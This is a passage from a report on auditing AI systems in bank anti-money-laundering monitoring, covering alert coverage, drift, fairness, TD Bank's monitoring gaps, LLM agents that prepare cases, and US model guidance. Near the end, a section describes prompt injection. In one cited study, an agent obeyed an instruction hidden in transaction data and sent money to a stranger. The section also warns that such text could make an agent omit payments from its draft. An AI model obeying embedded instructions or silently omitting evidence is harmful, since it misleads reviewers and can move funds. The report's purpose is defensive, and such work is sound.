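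The bank then links each feature to a risk and divides the contributions by the alert threshold. With a threshold of 0.80, this alert adds about 0.69 to the count for cash laundering and 0.31 to the count for high-risk countries. Adding up all alerts gives an approximate number of alerts for each risk. The result depends on the links being right. If the bank links every foreign transfer to trade-based laundering, money-mule alerts will make its coverage of trade-based laundering look better than it is.

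The third measure applies the same calculation to alerts that led to a SAR. If investigators record the risk on each SAR, the bank can count them.

A low count is ambiguous. If only 12 of the 20,880 alerts in the earlier example concern trade-based laundering, the bank may have few customers who trade abroad, or the model may be unable to detect the crime. The model's features offer one clue. The bank can also compare its reports with public information on criminal threats, adjusted for its own exposure, as the association recommends. Twelve alerts need more explanation at a bank with 4,000 importers than at one with 40. The most direct test is whether the model flags known or invented cases of trade-based laundering.

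Shapley values do not help sort missed cases by risk. A missed case has a low score, so the values mostly show why the model rated the customer as low-risk. The association wants analysts to assign these cases by hand.

Explanations may also be least reliable for patterns that lie mostly outside the data a model examines. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) compared the transactions an explanation method highlighted with those that belonged to the laundering scheme. For the best model, the overlap was about 35% for fan-in, in which many accounts pay one, but only 4% for a layered pattern called a stack. Most of the stack lay outside the part of the network the model examined. The percentages are rough because the comparison used only five transactions per pattern, and it used a different explanation method from Shapley values.

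### A library of difficult cases

The audit starts with a library of cases whose right answers are known. Good sources include wrongly closed alerts, referrals from branch staff, police inquiries that surprised the bank, and schemes described by the financial intelligence unit. A library built only from the model's successful alerts would leave out the cases it misses. The library also needs unusual but harmless cases, such as a charity that receives thousands of small donations after an earthquake. Auditors should withhold part of the library from the model's developers, who could otherwise tune the model to pass.

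Adding many rare cases to a sample distorts precision. Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026), in *AMLworld-Compact*, show how to correct for this. From 1,015,669 synthetic transactions, they kept all 1,251 illicit ones and 2,502 legitimate ones, favouring those a model was most likely to misclassify. Flagging everything would give a precision of 33.3% on this smaller set but only 0.123% on the full data. To estimate precision on the full data, they weight each legitimate transaction by the number it represents. Seven language models had precision of 32% to 34% on the smaller set, and the weighting showed that they did about as well as flagging everything would.

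Next, the auditor changes one fact at a time and checks whether the result changes sensibly. For the furniture importer with sixty individual payers, the tests might include these:

| Change | Sensible result |
|---|---|
| The company's name is in another language | No change |
| More of the money goes to a country the bank rates as high-risk | The same or higher risk |
| Invoices in the case file match all sixty payments | Lower risk, if the system reads the file |
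| The invoices match the amounts but name different payers | Little or no reduction in risk |

Developers can build some of these relationships into a model, for example by preventing its score from falling when a risk indicator rises. When an auditor changes facts in a case to test the model, those facts have to remain consistent with the rest of the case. If the auditor adds a payment but doesn't update the monthly total, the record could not exist. The auditor also has to check the final outcome, because a score can move in the right direction, say from 0.02 to 0.03, and the bank will still close the alert.

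Replaying past failures shows whether the bank has fixed them. As in a re-review, each case should contain only what the bank knew at the time. The auditor runs these cases, and several variants of each, whenever the model changes. If a new version catches the original case but only three of ten variants, it has probably learned that case rather than the pattern.

Finally, the auditor blanks individual fields, delays a feed by a day and removes whole sources of data. A common danger is that the software reads a missing value as zero, so a customer whose cash deposits failed to load appears to have made none. The system should detect the gap and send the case to a person. Public test data cannot replace this exercise. In *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, Nahimana and Gaba (2026) used a synthetic set of 9.5 million transactions with 17 kinds of laundering, which had no missing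 values. They warn that such data also lack the delayed corrections and changing formats of real systems.

### Drift, and when to switch a model off

Data drift is a change in the information entering a model, and model drift is a fall in its performance. Banks often measure data drift with the Population Stability Index. They divide a variable into ranges and compare the share of customers in each range at the start (e) with the share now (a):

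PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a/e).

If the share of customers using instant payments rises from 10% to 20%, the index is about 0.08. If the share involved in a new crime doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the index is only about 0.0007, even if the bank could identify every customer involved. A drift monitor can therefore detect a change in ordinary behaviour but miss the spread of a rare crime. The library, staff referrals and models that look for unusual behaviour are more likely to reveal it.

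A high index doesn't prove that anything is wrong. Nahimana and Gaba note that harvests, public holidays and seasons for sending money home change how Rwandans use mobile money. The Dutch Banking Association treats a breached limit as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a fault. The bank should still decide in advance which findings require immediate action.

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| A field the model relies on is missing | An analyst reviews the case |
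| The customer is unlike those in the training data | An analyst reviews the case |
| The bank launches a payment product | Analysts review samples until auditors have tested the model on it |
| Recall for one risk falls below its minimum | The bank stops closing that kind of alert automatically |
| A main data feed fails | The bank stops all automatic closure that depends on it |

Switching off a triage model sends its alerts back to analysts. In the earlier example, that means 10,008 more alerts and about 5,000 hours of work, so the bank needs a plan for finding the staff. If the bank switches off a model that generates alerts, analysts get fewer alerts and crime goes unnoticed, so it has to start a replacement, such as the old rules, at the same moment. In either case, the bank should name the person responsible for restoring the control and set a deadline for restoring it.

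### Errors that fall unevenly on customers

A model can also do worse for one group of customers than another. People who send money to family abroad, for example, may set off more alerts than people whose families live nearby. In this invented example, a bank compares two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent customers | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Innocent customers flagged | 1,800 | 600 |
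| True alerts | 90 | 30 |
| Share of innocent customers flagged | 2% | 6% |
| Share of alerts that prove false | 95.2% | 95.2% |

An innocent customer in group B is three times as likely to face an investigation. The industry's usual "false-positive rate", in the last row, does not differ between the groups, so fairness tests need to measure the share of innocent customers who are flagged.

The bank also found suspicious customers three times as often in group B, but this doesn't justify the extra alerts, because it raised alerts on group B three times as often. The bank cannot tell from these figures how much crime it would have found by looking equally hard at group A. Checking random samples of customers without alerts in both groups would help to estimate this. If analysts are quicker to suspect people in group B, some of the 30 "true" alerts may be mistakes as well.

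Auditors can also compare missed cases across groups. *Measuring Fairness in Financial Transaction Machine Learning Models* (2025) defines false-negative parity as the model being equally likely to miss a true case in every group. Since false positives and missed cases harm different people, a bank has reason to measure both. The bank may not be able to equalise every measure at once, and should record which ones it chose and why.

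These comparisons require the bank to know which group each customer belongs to. It usually has customers' ages and nationalities from identity checks. Data on ethnicity, religion and health is harder to use, because Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits processing it. Article 76 of the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation allows such processing when necessary to fight money laundering, with safeguards that include telling customers about it and preventing discriminatory decisions. A bank could reasonably argue that this exception covers fairness testing, because it cannot prevent discrimination without measuring it, but that interpretation is open to dispute.

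A bank without data on customers' demographic groups can estimate group membership from other data. *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026) uses postcodes to estimate the ethnic make-up of an area, then tests whether the model relies on different features in different areas. It finds no significant differences in a fraud dataset. However, a model can use the same features everywhere and still make more mistakes about one group, so this result does not show that innocent people in each group were equally likely to trigger an alert.

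Estimates from postcodes also shrink real differences between groups. If group B makes up 70% of the people in some postcodes and 5% in the rest, true rates of 2% for everyone else and 6% for group B would appear as 2.2% and 4.8%.

American lenders have tested models for discrimination for much longer. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) describes lenders that sort variables into green, yellow and red lists and ban the red ones. Monitoring teams could copy this without holding any data on ethnicity. One lender also considered a model low-risk if its predicted default rate for each group matched the group's past rate. This test transfers less well because a lender can observe a default, whereas a SAR records a suspicion, so matching past SAR rates could preserve past prejudice.

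### TD Bank

Whole types of transaction can also be missing from a monitoring system. TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and to violate anti-money-laundering law. It and its parent agreed to pay $1.8 billion, according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.*

From January 2018 to April 2024, the bank's automated system left 92% of transactions unmonitored, or 74% by value. The bank admitted these figures in a statement of facts agreed with the U.S. Department of Justice. They amount to 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion, some low-risk and some high-risk. Several of the gaps were much older:

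| Activity | What the bank did |
|---|---|
| Domestic transfers through the ACH network, which carries wages and bill payments | Monitored none after about 2011 |
| Cheques | Left most unmonitored after about 2011 |
| Large cash activity by businesses | Turned off several rules in about 2011 to adjust them, and left them off until late 2022 |
| Zelle, a service for paying other people by phone | Launched it in 2017 and screened none of it until March 2020 |

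When the bank did add Zelle to its monitoring, it used rules designed for wire transfers. Their thresholds were so high relative to Zelle's payment limits that they covered activity that "effectively could not occur through Zelle". The bank now nominally monitored Zelle, and executives told their regulator that it did.

Better alert review could not have revealed these gaps, because re-reviews start from alerts and an excluded transaction can't trigger one. Below-the-line sampling would also have missed them if it drew only on activity the system had scored. Even if the system and its analysts had caught 95% of the suspicious money in monitored transactions, they would have caught only about 25% of the total, assuming suspicious money was spread evenly by value.

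FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) goes beyond the facts in the bank's plea and includes findings that the bank neither admitted nor denied. Analysts closed alerts on a group of supposed precious-metals dealers when the other party's name contained a word such as "jewels", because they assumed the two were in the same trade. Better review could have corrected that mistake. But the bank had turned off the cash rule that would have produced more than 150 further alerts on the same group, so analysts never had those alerts to review.

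The bank would have found the main gap if, for each type of transaction, it had divided the number entering the monitoring system by the number in its payment records. According to FinCEN, the bank's coverage assessments after 2017 listed ACH payments as covered, although the system monitored only international ones. Nobody had tested which transactions reached the system, and the independent testers did not properly test the assessments.

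Some of the data that did reach the system was also wrong. In June 2023, about 7% of outgoing international wires carried the US country code instead of the code for their real destination, so rules for high-risk countries could miss them. The bank thought the fault might have existed for ten years.

In 2021, a bank employee's referral led an investigator to accounts possibly linked to human trafficking, many of which used Zelle and similar services. No automated alert had flagged the activity. The investigator gave a senior manager examples of what the bank was missing, but the bank did not introduce a rule designed for Zelle until February 2023.

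The wider gap became obvious that summer, when the bank compared its old monitoring system with a planned replacement that would cover about $1 trillion more in wire transfers over five and a half months. Between August 2023 and February 2024, executives saw at least four presentations on the difference. FinCEN found that the executives neither told regulators nor added temporary controls, and that the bank began to address the risk only after a regulator learned of the gaps.

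## Approving cases prepared by language models

At TD Bank, whole types of transaction never reached an analyst. An AI agent that prepares a case can create a similar but smaller gap, because the analyst sees only the records the agent includes.

An analyst who investigates the furniture importer by hand opens the statements, the customer file and the search results, and knows roughly what they have looked at. If an agent built on a language model does this work, the analyst receives a finished page with a proposed disposition. They can find false statements on the page by checking it against the account. But suppose the agent accurately describes 58 payments that match furniture orders and omits two payments from an account the police have asked about. Every sentence is true and nothing on the page shows that payments are missing, so a reviewer prone to automation bias has little reason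 to look further.

First National Bank of Omaha says its AI agents halve the time it takes to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). A case study by the supplier, Nasdaq Verafin, *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage*, quotes the bank's chief risk officer as saying that adopting them "wasn't a major leap". Faster research doesn't show that the decisions are as good as before. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise caution about banks' claims to have adopted AI, because the industry has no clear definition of adoption or way to measure the return.

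### Measuring what an agent leaves out

Researchers can measure omissions on a public blockchain because they have the complete record of transfers. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) used 24 real cryptocurrency cases with about five million transfers. An agent started from a few known transfers, searched for others connected to the crime and submitted a list. The test software logged every transfer the agent saw, so the team could distinguish transfers the agent never found from those it found but left out.

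With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the agent saw 85% of the relevant transfers in an average case and submitted 69% of the relevant ones it had seen. In one case it saw all 189 relevant transfers but submitted only the one the researchers had given it at the start.

The team also compared four models on the largest case, which concerned the exchange Bybit:

| Model | Relevant transfers seen | Share of those submitted | Submitted transfers that were relevant |
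|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.95% | 52.2% | 91.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.19% | 4.6% | 93.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.82% | 2.4% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.89% | 3.7% | 87.4% |

A reviewer who checked only the submitted transfers would have rated GPT-5.6 Luna best. On average, it saw about 3,600 relevant transfers but submitted only about 90. Bybit is an extreme case, with almost 200,000 relevant transfers and a limit of 50 rounds of searching, and few bank alerts are nearly as large. Some omissions are also deliberate. In another case, 192 of the 193 transfers the agent saw and left out had a value of zero. Fu and colleagues therefore recommend recording decisions to leave transfers out, so that a reviewer can tell a deliberate exclusion from an oversight.

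*Detection, Attribution, Narration* describes how the Singapore bank OCBC chose a model to explain money-mule alerts to its analysts. Evaluators rated 20 explanations from each model on a scale from 1 to 5, using criteria including factual accuracy and completeness, without knowing which model had written each one. GPT-OSS-120B scored 4.20 for accuracy but only 2.90 for completeness. Qwen3-Next-80B scored 3.65 for accuracy and 3.30 for completeness, and Gemma-3-27B scored lowest on both. The bank chose GPT-OSS-120B, which was also the fastest.

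The explanations were incomplete partly because the models received only the ten features, out of 280, that had most affected the score. All 20 alerts concerned confirmed mules, so the test cannot show whether the explanations would make an innocent customer look guilty. OCBC had used the system for one month, with three analysts, when it published these results.

### Triage with cited evidence

Requiring a language model to cite a record for each claim is one way to control what it writes. Torres, Cheng and Hu tested this on synthetic data in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026). Their main dataset, SynthAML, imitates a Danish bank's confidential records and contains 20,000 alerts and over 16 million transactions. They also used AMLSim, a simulator that plants known laundering patterns among ordinary payments.

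For each alert, the system retrieves a small set of evidence, including bank policies, the customer's profile, the reason for the alert, the transactions and similar past cases. Each item has an identifier. The language model then proposes to dismiss, monitor or escalate the alert. It must cite items to support its reasons and list separately any evidence that is missing or counts against its proposal. Another program checks that the cited items exist and that the amounts and dates in the draft match them, and returns faulty drafts for correction.

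Finally, the system alters the facts, much as an auditor would when testing the importer's case. It may change a counterparty's risk rating and check whether the recommendation changes. It may also remove a record the model cited and run the model again. If the model still gives the same reasons, it was probably not relying on that record.

The results below concern the decision to escalate. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), so it is low if either is low.

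| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Wrong numbers | Invented policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.29 | – | – |
| Machine learning on account networks | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.56 | – | – |
| Language model without retrieval | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Language model with retrieval | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Full system, with altered-fact checks | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

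Without retrieval, the language model did worse than ordinary machine learning, partly because it saw only a summary of the alert and some transactions. Retrieval accounted for most of the improvement in F1, and the altered-fact checks added 0.03. The full system missed a quarter of the suspicious alerts, slightly more than the simple rules did, but it raised far fewer false alarms.

Torres and colleagues define an unsupported claim as a sentence that introduces facts found in no cited record, but they give no figure for such claims. The nearest measure, the share of sentences whose cited records contained the names and amounts mentioned, was 54% without retrieval and 88% for the full system. An analyst reading a ten-sentence account from the full system can therefore expect about one sentence that its citations do not support. When the researchers removed an important record, the full system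 adjusted its reasons or recommendation appropriately 76% of the time.

The team tried a large and a small language model but named neither, and published one set of results without margins of error. None of the measures of evidence quality counts relevant records that the retrieval step missed, so a written account could score perfectly on citations and still omit important payments.

### Drafting suspicious activity reports

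Once an analyst decides to escalate a case, someone has to write the suspicious activity report (SAR). In *Co-Investigator AI*, Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025) first asked models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 to write the narrative directly from the case data. The drafts were reasonable in simple cases, but in complex ones they contained invented interactions and transactions. Correcting those drafts took up all the time the models had saved.

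The team then divided the work among several agents. One suggests likely crimes, using warning signs in the data and conventional machine-learning models. A planning agent chooses which of seven specialist agents to run, each covering a topic such as payment speed, high-risk countries or disputed transactions. Another agent searches outside sources such as news and sanctions lists. A drafting agent writes the narrative, and a validation agent checks it against the specialists' findings before an investigator edits it. This check can catch a finding the draft left out, but not a fact every specialist missed.

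Six investigators from one financial technology company rated the drafts from 1 to 5. The average was 3.52 for completeness and 3.06 for time saved, while the agent that looks for unusual locations scored 5.00. The paper divides these ratings by five and presents the results as percentages, including "perfect accuracy" for the location agent and a saving of around 61% of investigators' time. But the ratings are opinions, and even the lowest possible rating would convert to 20%. The 3.06 for time saved is barely above the middle of the scale, and the paper doesn't report that anyone timed the work.

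The paper doesn't report how many drafts were rated, how much the ratings varied, which model wrote the drafts, or whether the raters investigated the cases themselves. A rater who only reads a draft can judge whether it is clear and covers the expected topics, but can't tell whether the agent overlooked an account. During development, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared drafts with narratives written by investigators, which is closer to a test for omissions, but the paper publishes no scores. A bank could do better by having investigators investigate and write up a sample of cases without seeing the drafts, then counting the important facts that appear in only one of the two versions.

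### When a search finds nothing

The most detailed evidence on how agents go wrong while investigating comes from computer security, not finance. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave agents 1,247 alerts about activity on a computer network, 225 of which came from an attack. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 and could search the network's logs before dismissing or escalating an alert. They missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts under each of five common ways of organising the work.

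Many of the missed attacks followed searches that returned no records. In a method called ReAct, the agent chooses each search based on the last result. It dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. A search may find nothing because the agent chose the wrong machine or the wrong hour, so an empty result doesn't rule out an attack. Dismissing the alert is still usually correct, because most alerts are harmless. Across the five methods, investigations that found no records ended in 937 correct dismissals and 211 missed attacks.

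Asking the agent to review its own work made the results worse. With Self-Refine, the agent corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. With Chain-of-Verification, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. The agent's earlier reasoning was still in its context during the review, and with Self-Refine it made 74 of the 95 changes without any new record. The agents also searched about as much before dismissing an alert as before escalating it, although a dismissal ends the investigation.

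The team then built AIDA, which separates these roles. One agent investigates and commits to a conclusion. A challenger sees the conclusion and the evidence, but not the investigator's reasoning, and points out contradictions or gaps. A judge then decides or orders more searches, and it needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed 7 attacks (3.1%), compared with 91 (40.4%) under the best earlier method.

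The challenger probably contributed little to that fall in missed attacks. The judge overturned the investigating agent 31 times, always correctly, but every reversal removed a false alarm and none caught a missed attack. In a smaller test with 54 attacks, the investigating agent caught 50 by itself, as many as the full system did. The fall therefore seems to come mainly from better searching. AIDA's investigating agent treats an empty search result as inconclusive, and the system made about twice as many searches before dismissing a case as before escalating one.

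The test was also easier than it appears from the headline figure. Two web-server rules raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so escalating every alert from those rules would have caught 97.8% of attack alerts with no false alarms. In a second scenario, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attacks. It missed the other because a narrow search returned only the original alert, and the investigator, challenger and judge all accepted that incomplete evidence.

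The results depended heavily on the model. Under the same procedure, the small open model Qwen3.5 9B did as well as GPT-4.1, while GPT-OSS 120B, which OCBC chose for its explanations, missed 39% of attacks. A bank that changes the model therefore has to test the whole procedure again.

The lesson about empty searches is more likely to carry over to financial crime than the 3.1% figure. Most bank alerts are also harmless, so an agent that closes a case whenever it finds no bad press will usually be right, even if it searched for only one of a name's four spellings. The benefit of a challenger is less certain, because network attacks leave technical traces, whereas laundering often consists of payments that would be ordinary if the customer's story were true. Agents can't settle the importer's case by debating the existing file, because somebody has to ask for the invoices.

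### What a reviewer needs before approving

The reviewer needs to be able to check the claims in a case and find out what the case omits. To make the claims checkable, each one should link to the record behind it, so that the reviewer can open an invoice, for example, instead of relying on a summary. Software should confirm that each link works and that the figures match the records. In the triage study by Torres and colleagues, only 62% of the citations from the language model without retrieval pointed to evidence it had been given.

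Reviewers can't find omitted records by following links, so the page should also account for every record. If 74 payments reached the importer's account during the period, the page might show that the agent examined 60 and excluded 14, with a reason for each exclusion. Ordinary software should count the payments, because an agent that overlooked one may also leave it out of the total.

The reviewer also needs a log of every search, including its exact terms, dates and sources. AIDA's log shows whether a search found nothing or failed to run. Otherwise, "no adverse news" could mean that the news service was down. A separate program without a language model writes AIDA's search results to the log, and entries cannot be overwritten. A bank should copy this arrangement, because an agent's own description of its searches may be wrong.

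Closing a case should require stronger evidence than escalating it. An unexplained pattern is enough to escalate the importer, but closing the case requires a positive explanation, such as invoices that match both the payments and the payers. This rule gives analysts more work. AIDA sent them 18.4% of alerts, while the five earlier methods sent between 8.5% and 14.0%. In that test, 18% of the alerts were attacks, so most of the extra work was justified. At a bank where only 4% of alerts are true, many harmless customers will have no document that justifies closing the case. The bank can limit the burden by applying the rule only to alerts worth investigating, and by treating escalation as a request for human review rather than an accusation.

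A reviewer must also be able to run new queries. Suppose they notice that two of the importer's payers share an address and want to know who else uses it. If the screen offers only "approve" and "return", or if another team has to run the search, most reviewers will let the question go. Reviewers who cannot run their own queries also lack the independent access to evidence that meaningful human intervention requires.

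The bank then has to find out whether reviewers use these tools. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes counting human approval only when logs show that it is substantive, with reviewers taking time and sometimes editing or rejecting proposals. If reviewers accept everything by reflex, the draft classifies the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest. The draft also suggests planting wrong proposals, which is a better test because a high approval rate is weak evidence of whether reviewers are checking. A bank should plant omissions too. It can take a settled case, remove the decisive payment from the summary but leave it in the account, and count how many reviewers find it.

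### Text written by the people under investigation

The subject of an investigation often writes part of the evidence. Anyone who sends a payment can usually add a message, and customers supply their own invoices, websites and explanations. A payment message addressed to the bank's software would make a human analyst suspicious, but a language model may follow the instructions in it, because the model receives both its instructions and its evidence as text. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

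*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attack in a simulated bank. A user asked an agent running on Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, about a past payment, and the agent followed an instruction hidden in the transaction data and sent money to a stranger. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, gives high priority to attacks through retrieved documents because the attacker does not need direct access to the agent. Tests of fraud-investigation agents do not always cover malicious text. For example, *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) describes an agent system for card fraud whose evaluation covered 500 investigations but did not focus on resistance to attack.

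The system should treat payment messages and customer documents as data. It can place them in marked fields and tell the model to ignore any commands they contain. A model may still follow one, so the bank also has to restrict what the agent can do. On the scale that Hsu and colleagues propose, drafting a document for a person is fully reversible, while moving money or filing a SAR is not. An agent that prepares cases needs permission to read and draft, but not to release payments, close alerts or file reports.

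Restricting the agent's permissions does not protect the draft it writes. A hidden instruction could lead the agent to omit a payment from the draft, so the reviewer would receive an accurate but incomplete page. The reviewer should therefore see the original messages beside the summary, and the system should escalate any case where a message appears to address the software. The bank can test this defence by adding harmless instructions to copies of old cases and checking whether the agent's evidence or recommendation changes.

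## Who answers when a decision is wrong

Suppose an AI agent prepares a page on the furniture importer, an analyst approves it, and the bank closes the alert. A year later, the police establish that the sixty payers were victims of a fake investment scheme. The agent had left two telling payments off the page. The analyst signed the closure, the head of monitoring runs the system, a committee approved its use and a vendor built it, so each can truthfully say that someone else shares responsibility.

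Assigning responsibility is difficult partly because people use "responsible" for four different roles. The decision-maker settles the outcome of an alert. The control owner decides how the control works, including its thresholds, its staffing and what analysts see on screen. The checker looks for errors in the decisions or in the control. The liable party bears the legal consequences, such as a fine, a damages claim or a ban from the industry.

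Making a decision, owning the control, being liable and being able to notice a mistake often fall to different parties. When a triage model closes an alert, no person makes that decision, but someone owns the threshold. The firm is usually liable, although only people inside it could have noticed the mistake. It is common to confuse the person who made a decision with the owner of the control. If the bank in the example only disciplines the analyst, the agent will keep leaving payments off its pages.

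### Dividing the duties

The following division would suit a large bank. Each role needs a named holder and a deputy.

| Duty | Who holds it | Separation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Setting thresholds and the tolerance for missed cases | The risk committee, on a proposal from the head of monitoring | Whoever controls the investigators' budget has no vote |
| Approving automatic closure | The head of financial-crime compliance, separately for each kind of alert | Developers and vendors supply evidence but do not approve |
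| Deciding a case | The analyst, or a manager or committee when the bank may end a relationship | The person deciding can open the evidence and run new searches |
| Re-review | A quality lead | Reports to someone other than the analysts' manager |
| Model validation | The head of model validation | Did not build the model or set its tolerance |
| Audit | The head of internal audit, who reports to the board | Runs no part of the control |
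| Stopping the system | The head of monitoring, or the duty manager at night | Needs nobody's permission to stop it, but someone else approves the restart |

Stopping the system is the duty most likely to be assigned but not carried out when needed. A manager whose bonus depends on a small backlog has a reason not to send 10,000 closed alerts back to analysts. Someone must also be available to respond to an outage at two in the morning. The bank should therefore let the head of validation stop automatic closure as well, and should rehearse a stop at least once.

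A payment firm with twelve employees can't assign a different person to each of seven roles. It can make one person responsible for both the thresholds and the power to stop the system, since both are part of running the control. Someone else should re-review the results, and the firm may have to pay an outsider to do it.

With the roles settled, the bank can work out who should answer for the importer. If the analyst could have opened the account and didn't, the analyst made a poor decision. If the screen offered only "approve" and "return", the head of monitoring is responsible for that fault. If nobody had tested whether the agent omits payments, the head of validation has to explain why. More than one of these may be true. The bank also needs a record of who held each role and when, because missed laundering is often discovered years later, after people have changed jobs.

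### American guidance on models

American bank supervisors issued detailed guidance in 2011 on who should do what with a bank's models, and replaced it on 17 April 2026. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) compares the two texts. The 2011 guidance called for a review of every model at least once a year and suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. It also called for the board or its delegates to approve the bank's policies annually, and for the board to receive audit findings about models.

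The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* sets no fixed timetable and does not list duties for the board. It says a bank benefits from "clear roles and responsibilities with well-defined accountability", and that sound practice identifies who is responsible for development, validation and monitoring. It keeps the idea of effective challenge, meaning criticism from people with the expertise to find a fault, enough independence to remain objective, and enough standing to get the fault fixed. Internal audit generally judges whether this work is rigorous, rather than repeating it.

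The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on how the old principles applied to anti-money-laundering systems. Under that statement, each bank decided whether its system counted as a model, but a simple tool that flagged transactions on a single factor did not count as one.

Under the new definition, a model is a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. This excludes deterministic rules without such a theory behind them, as well as generative and agentic AI, which the agencies describe as novel and rapidly evolving. If a bank uses a rule to flag cash deposits, a machine-learning model to close half of the alerts, and an agent to prepare the rest for analysts, the guidance covers only the machine-learning model. Guidance limited to such models would barely have applied to TD Bank's worst gaps, which involved rules that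 the bank had switched off and payments that never reached the system.

The agencies expect a bank's general risk management to determine the controls on anything the guidance excludes. The guidance is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models.

The new guidance is also not enforceable. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that departing from it will not "alone" lead to supervisory criticism. However, a footnote in the guidance preserves supervisors' power to act against violations of law and unsafe practices that result from poor model management. The law requires banks to run an effective anti-money-laundering programme, so a bank whose untested triage model closes hundreds of true cases could still face supervisory action.

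There is a reasonable case for the change, since annual review of every model takes validators away from the few that could do serious harm. Banks can now concentrate on those models, but supervisors may intervene later. Under the old text, an examiner could ask why nobody had reviewed the triage model that year. A missed review is no longer a ground for criticism in itself, so the examiner has to show that the bank's management of the model is unsafe or breaks the law, which is hard when the evidence of harm is in alerts nobody has read.

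The agencies promised a request for information (a public call for evidence) on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. In April, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it expected the request "in the near future". On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and it does not appear to have been published by early December.

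### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC alone has partly filled the gap. On 4 November 2026, it gave its examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of "super intelligence", the US administration's current term for AI. The OCC (2026) describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems, because the April principles already cover other models. Fraud detection is among the uses it lists.

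The framework bases risk on the consequences of failure, how much agency the bank has handed over and how much human oversight there is. Technical sophistication matters less. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. By this measure, an automatic block on a customer's account needs more control than an elaborate case summary that an analyst can check.

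Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes two forms of human oversight. A human "in the loop" reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it. A human "on the loop" actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Automatic closure followed by sampling some weeks later fits neither description well, since nobody approves the closures beforehand or watches them happen. The board and senior management may also name accountable executives and an owner for each use of AI.

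The word "may" matters because the framework gives examiners points to consider but sets no requirements or supervisory expectations for banks. An examiner could ask who owns the agent that prepares cases, but a bank without an answer would not have broken any rule in the framework.

The OCC prepared the document with the help of AI and says that a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content. A bank's log often has a similar entry, which shows that someone claims to have done the review, but not who that was, what they read or what they changed.

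*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that three American regulators have been questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether the banks can control increasingly autonomous systems. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, now have a common set of questions, documents and risk tiers for examining AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). There is also political pressure for more scrutiny. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies that left agentic AI out of their guidance. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners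 to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

### FinCEN's proposed rule

The legal duty to run a monitoring programme may also change. In April 2026, FinCEN, the OCC and two other agencies proposed new rules for anti-money-laundering programmes, and the Federal Reserve published a matching proposal on 7 July. All were still proposals when Morrison Foerster reviewed the field on 26 October. Banks would have to build FinCEN's national priorities into their risk assessments and direct resources to higher-risk customers and activities. Supervisors would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures rather than "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones.

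That distinction would treat automated decisions differently from analysts' decisions, even if the mistakes were identical. An analyst who misreads one file makes an isolated error, but an error in a threshold recurs in every similar case, as in the earlier example of a triage model that closed all 120 suspicious alerts about small businesses. Each closure might look immaterial, but together they are one systemic failure with one owner. A bank that moves decisions from analysts to a model will therefore have fewer isolated errors to explain and more systemic ones.

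A committee that chose a lax tolerance would bear the blame alone, because of the proposal's limits on independent testers described earlier. The committee should therefore record why it chose that figure.

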